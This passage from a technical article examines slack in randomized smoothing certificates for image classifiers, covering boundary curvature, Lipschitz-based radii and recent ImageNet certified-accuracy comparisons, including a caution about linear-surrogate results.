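Φ(−β) × ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ),

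where κᵢ is the boundary's curvature, measured in units of 1/σ, in each direction along it. A flat boundary has κᵢ = 0 everywhere, and the share is Φ(−β).

Small curvatures add up because an image has many dimensions. At β = 1.28, a flat boundary gives the other class 10% of the vote. If the boundary bends away from the image with βκᵢ = 0.002 in 1,000 directions, that share falls to 3.7%. If it bends around the image by the same amount, the share rises to 27%. The nearest error of f is equally far away in all three cases. The certificate computes the radius from the vote alone, as if the boundary were flat, but when the boundary is curved, an attacker has to go further than that radius to reach a tie.

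Maho and colleagues illustrate the first kind of bending with an image attacked on the base network. They had to move the image about 4.0 past the boundary of f, in the direction of the attack, before the smoothed prediction changed. They suggest that natural images may often lie where the regions of the other classes bulge towards them, in which case the noise mostly misses the nearby errors.

An attack cannot prove that a certificate is too small, because a failed attack may have missed an error. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* gives direct evidence of slack. It compares two noise levels and finds that many vote shares rose with the noise.

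### Assuming a Lipschitz base network

The 2025 certificate of Delattre and colleagues, for networks whose scores change gradually, suggests an explanation for the slack that can be measured. If the scores cannot change by more than L per unit of distance, the worst case is a ramp of width 1/L. The ramp acts roughly like extra noise, and for votes that are not too lopsided it multiplies the radius by about

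√(1 + 1/(12L²σ²)).

At L = 4 and σ = 0.12 the factor is 1.17, which accounts for the increase from 1.28σ to 1.50σ described earlier.

Delattre and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant L of CIFAR-10 networks by searching for the steepest change within 0.15 of an image. They compared this estimate with the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is a guaranteed upper bound on L. LiResNet is designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, while ResNet-110 is an ordinary network.

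| Network and training noise | Measured L | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet, σ = 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 |
| LiResNet, σ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110, none | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110, σ = 0.25 | 25 | 3 trillion |
| ResNet-110, σ = 0.5 | 19 | 10 billion |
| ResNet-110, σ = 1.0 | 3.8 | 132 billion |

Training on noise makes both networks much smoother. But the radius depends on the product Lσ, which stays large for ordinary networks. For the ResNet-110 trained and smoothed at σ = 0.5, Lσ is 9.5 and the radius grows by less than 0.1%. Gradual scores therefore explain almost none of the slack in the usual set-up, where the smoothing noise matches the training noise. Delattre and colleagues note that their radius approaches the standard one when σ is large.

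Their experiment used a more favourable combination, a LiResNet trained with noise of 0.5 but smoothed with noise of only 0.12. It compared three curves on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images: standard certified accuracy, certified accuracy with the Lipschitz assumption, and accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack. The Lipschitz assumption brought certified accuracy closer to the attack results, but a gap remained. For these settings, the formula above gives a radius about 12% larger with the measured L of 4.8, and about 8% larger with the guaranteed limit of 6.

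Both curves that Delattre and colleagues compared are probably too high. They searched for L only within a distance of 0.15, while noisy copies at σ = 0.12 are about 6.7 away from the image. They add that an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier would have lowered the measured robustness.

### ImageNet in 2025 and 2026

The formula has not changed since 2019. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, compares the privacy, Rényi and worst-case routes to a certificate and reports that the worst-case route performs best. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the same lower and upper bounds on a vote share at distance r. But certified accuracy has risen a lot, mainly because the base classifier f has become better at recognising noisy images.

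Salman and colleagues credit their results to better base classifiers, not to a new certificate. With the same ResNet-50 design as in 2019, adversarial training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5.

The larger change was to stop training the classifier on noise. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), in 2020 Salman and others placed a denoising network in front of a classifier already trained on clean images, and in 2022 Carlini and others replaced the denoiser with an existing diffusion model. They run the diffusion model for a single step, chosen so that the noise level it expects matches σ, and the theorem applies unchanged.

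The 2023 system of Delattre and colleagues, which also puts a denoiser in front of the classifier, reached 69.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, about 21 percentage points more than the best 2019 network. At radius 1.0 it led by about 15 points when it counted votes, and averaging scores added only 2.3 more, so nearly all of the gain came from the network. In 2025 Shpilevskiy and colleagues used a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. With a single denoising step at σ = 1.0, it scored 62.0% at radius 0, compared with 44% for the 2019 ResNet-50.

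A comparison from 2026 covers methods without a diffusion denoiser. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report these ImageNet accuracies at σ = 0.5:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing, network trained without noise | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Standard smoothing, network trained with noise | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
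| Ensemble of networks trained with noise | 61.2% | 50.1% | 39.6% |
| UCAN, asymmetric noise | 65.3% | 58.9% | 50.1% |
| Lin and colleagues' surrogate | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

The second row nearly reproduces the 2019 figures for this noise level, 46% and 37%. The first two rows use the same formula and σ, so the difference between them comes entirely from the base classifier, as does the gain from an ensemble. UCAN changes the noise, so its gain cannot be attributed to the network alone.

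The last row is not a certified accuracy in the usual sense. Lin and colleagues approximate the network near the image by a linear function instead of running it on noisy copies. They calculate how noise would affect that function and draw their samples from the resulting distribution. Their confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error.

That error can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the smoothed classifier's accuracy at σ = 0.5 is 8.4% when measured by direct sampling but 85.4% when computed with the surrogate, which also gives a certified accuracy of 75.2% at radius 1.0. The noise moves an image by about 28 in L2 norm, far outside the region where a linear approximation of the network is reliable.
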